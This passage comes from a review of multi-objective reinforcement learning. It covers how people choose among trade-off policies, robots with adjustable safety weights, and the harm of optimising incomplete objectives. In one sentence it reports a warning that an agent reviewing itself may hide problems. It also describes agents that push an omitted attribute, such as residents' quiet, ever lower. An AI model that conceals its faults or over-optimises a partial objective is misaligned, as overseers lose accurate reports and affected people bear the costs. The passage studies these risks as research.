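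Later work adds little evidence about people choosing policies. In *From Overload to Convergence* (2026), people negotiated with an AI over one to seven issues. Those with a visual aid kept their payoffs steady as the number of issues grew, and reported less mental effort than those without it. This suggests that good displays help with many objectives, but the participants were negotiating a deal rather than choosing a policy from a set. *ParetoChat* (2026), an interface that lets users search for trade-offs through a language model, was tested with a simulated decision-maker instead of people, using the number of options it had to inspect as a proxy for mental effort.

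### Similar returns, different behaviour

A table of returns can omit differences in behaviour that matter to the person choosing a policy. Osika, Zatarain-Salazar and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Trade-offs*, trained a simulated car with 1,000 weightings of speed, safety and keeping right, and obtained 12 undominated policies, all of which avoided collisions. Three of the fastest had similar returns, but two overtook smoothly while the third kept a long way behind the car in front.

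To show such differences, they looked for the states where each policy's choice of action mattered most. They measured a state's importance as the gap between the Q-values of its best and worst actions. The gap is small on an empty road but may be large close behind a slow lorry. For each policy, a program picked the five most important states from 50 runs and made short videos of them. It then grouped the policies by their returns and these states, so a user could start with one representative of each group.

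Grouping policies by returns alone and grouping them by behaviour alone gave results that agreed at close to chance level. This may be partly because the program matches the five states by their position in a list, so it treats two policies with the same states in a different order as different. The researchers watched the videos themselves and call user studies a critical next step.

### Changing the trade-off during use

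People may not know which policy they want until they have tried one. In *Adaptive Alignment*, Harland, Vamplew and colleagues (2024) propose an agent that adjusts without being asked. It begins with a default policy and watches for reactions such as a change in facial expression. It works out which objective caused the reaction and switches to another policy in the set. It can also move to the neighbouring policy on the front, which makes each change smaller but the adjustment slower.

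One suggested way to interpret a reaction is to multiply its strength by how far each objective fell short of an ideal value. If the ideal is 10 for both speed and care and the robot is running A, a frown shifts it towards care, because only care fell short. Under B, both fall short by 6, so the robot can't tell from a frown which one the user minded. The frown might also have been about something other than the robot.

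Harland and colleagues report no experiments. They warn that an agent that reviews itself may hide problems, and that a correction comes only after the unwanted behaviour. They recommend that the agent explain its changes, and suggest that it may also need to make amends.

Robots with manually adjustable trade-offs already exist. De Heuvel, Sethuraman and Bennewitz (2024), in *Learning Adaptive Multi-Objective Robot Navigation with Demonstrations*, trained a robot to drive past a person towards a goal. Its policy takes three adjustable weights, for keeping its distance, saving time and imitating a demonstrated route. In simulation, the robot reached the goal every time without a collision, over 100 runs across the range of weightings. With all the weight on distance, it stayed 1.18 metres from the person on average at the closest point, compared with 0.64 metres for a robot trained only to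 reach the goal and avoid collisions. The policy also responded to the weights on two real robots, although one weaved from side to side when it had to keep the greatest distance. A program supplied the demonstrations, and no users tested the controls.

### When adjustment removes someone else's protection

Users of this robot cannot turn off collision avoidance, because the weight on it is fixed. The robot loses 1,000 points for a collision and, even with all the adjustable weight on saving time, only 10 points for each step. At that setting, a collision is as bad as 100 extra steps, or 20 seconds of driving. The whole trip took about 17 seconds, so a collision would have lost the robot more points than it could have saved by finishing sooner.

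A fixed weight does not guarantee a fixed level of safety. As users asked the robot to stay farther from the person, it drove closer to other obstacles, which de Heuvel and colleagues say raised the risk of collision.

Whether users should control a weight depends on who bears the consequences. An owner can reasonably decide how close the robot comes when it passes them, but the same setting also determines how much space it gives strangers. An agent that adapts to its user's reactions could give strangers less space without anyone intending it, because it sees an impatient user frown at delays but isn't watching the reaction of a pedestrian it nearly hit.

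Limiting the weights may not be enough to protect that pedestrian. If a city required a weight of at least 0.4 on care, customers could still give speed a weight of 0.6 and get A, which scores 0 for care. It would be safer to remove A from the set before customers choose, or to let only the city change the weight on care.

### Choices made before the set exists

People can choose only from the policies they are offered. Vamplew and colleagues say that when an agent serves many people, its objectives must cover everything that any of them considers relevant. The choice of teachers also limits the set. With the two neighbours as teachers, LEMUR cannot give speed a weight below 0.3, so the set would have no policy trained for a pedestrian who wanted a weight of 0.1.

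Someone also decides how many policies to offer. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim et al., 2025) looks for a small set that is nearly optimal for a whole family of fairness rules, ranging from the average return to the return of the worst-off person. For the two neighbours, A is best under the average and B under the worst-off rule. C never comes first, so a set of A and B contains the best policy for every rule in the family. Offering only A would make the set easier to understand, and A would always score at least 75% of the best available score, but the set would then leave out the policy that is best for the worst-off neighbour.

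### What happens to an omitted objective

Leaving an objective off the list can be worse than giving it too little weight. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study an agent whose objective covers only some of the attributes people care about. People's utility rises with every attribute, but resources are limited, so improving some attributes eventually means sacrificing others. The agent keeps improving the listed attributes as far as it can. Their theorem states that, for any level of utility, however low, the agent eventually pushes people below it if two conditions hold:

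- Changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than any given level of utility. (Formally, for every level of utility, the set of feasible states that reach it is compact.)
- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

The result holds for any incomplete list of attributes and any algorithm the agent uses. If the compactness condition fails, an agent can pursue at least one incomplete objective without this guaranteed loss.

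Suppose the delivery robot can beep to clear people out of its way. Without beeping, it has 10 points to divide between speed and care, neither of which can fall below zero. Beeping at level b gives it b more points to divide but lowers the score for residents' quiet by b²/10. For simplicity, the total benefit is the sum of the three scores.

| Beeping level | Speed plus care | Quiet | Total benefit |
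|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 5 | 15 | −2.5 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 20 | −10 | 10 |
| 20 | 30 | −40 | −10 |

If quiet is not on the list, training raises the beeping to its maximum. Whether people still gain overall depends on how low quiet, the omitted attribute, can fall. They do if the horn stops at level 5, but if it reaches level 20, they would have been better off with no beeping.

Computing the full Pareto front over speed and care doesn't help. For any policy that beeps at less than the maximum level, a louder policy is faster and just as careful, so the quieter one is dominated and isn't on the front. With a maximum level of 20, every policy on the front scores −40 for quiet, whatever balance of speed and care the user chooses. The theorem applies to any objective that increases with every listed attribute, including every weighted sum with positive weights.

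Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing, but can list only two of them. Whichever two they list, people end up worse off than at the start, although pursuing revenue and engagement quality helps at first.

The theorem is about optimisation without limit, and an agent that stops early may do more good than harm. One remedy is to forbid the agent from changing omitted attributes, but this is difficult when nobody has listed them. Another is to update the objective regularly. If the agent wastes no resources and makes only small changes between updates, people can gain each time by listing the attributes that currently give them the most value for the resources used. In this example, residents would complain about the noise and the engineers would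 add quiet to the list. People might also notice the problem by watching the robot, even though they could not see it in the returns for speed and care. Harland and colleagues suggest that a user's reactions, such as disliking every policy in the set, could point to missing objectives.

### Does a set only postpone the decision?

Someone could object that a set of policies doesn't settle the choice of trade-off, because an operator still has to pick a policy. The operator may know less about the system than its developers and may keep the default. In that case the developers have made the decision, and have spent extra on training policies that nobody uses. Residents may also find it harder to hold anyone responsible, because the developers can say that the operator chose the policy and the operator can say that the developers supplied it.

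One argument for choosing after training is that people choose better when they can see what each option gives up. Before training, a city would have to decide in the abstract how much speed a point of care is worth, whereas afterwards it can see that moving from A to B gives up six points of speed for four of care. Osika and colleagues cite research suggesting that people often form their preferences only when they have to choose. Hayes and colleagues also point out that combining the objectives in advance shifts responsibility for the trade-off from the people affected to the developer.

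The reply is convincing when someone with the authority to choose examines the options, and when the list includes the drawbacks that matter. The Amsterdam experts could examine their options within minutes, although the way the program asked its questions still influenced at least one choice. The reply is much weaker for a consumer product whose users never open the settings, where the default deserves as much scrutiny as a single policy would. A set could have helped with the traffic light that kept one road on red. If its designers had also listed the waiting time on each road, they could have seen before installing it that it kept the number of stops low by making drivers on one road wait forever.
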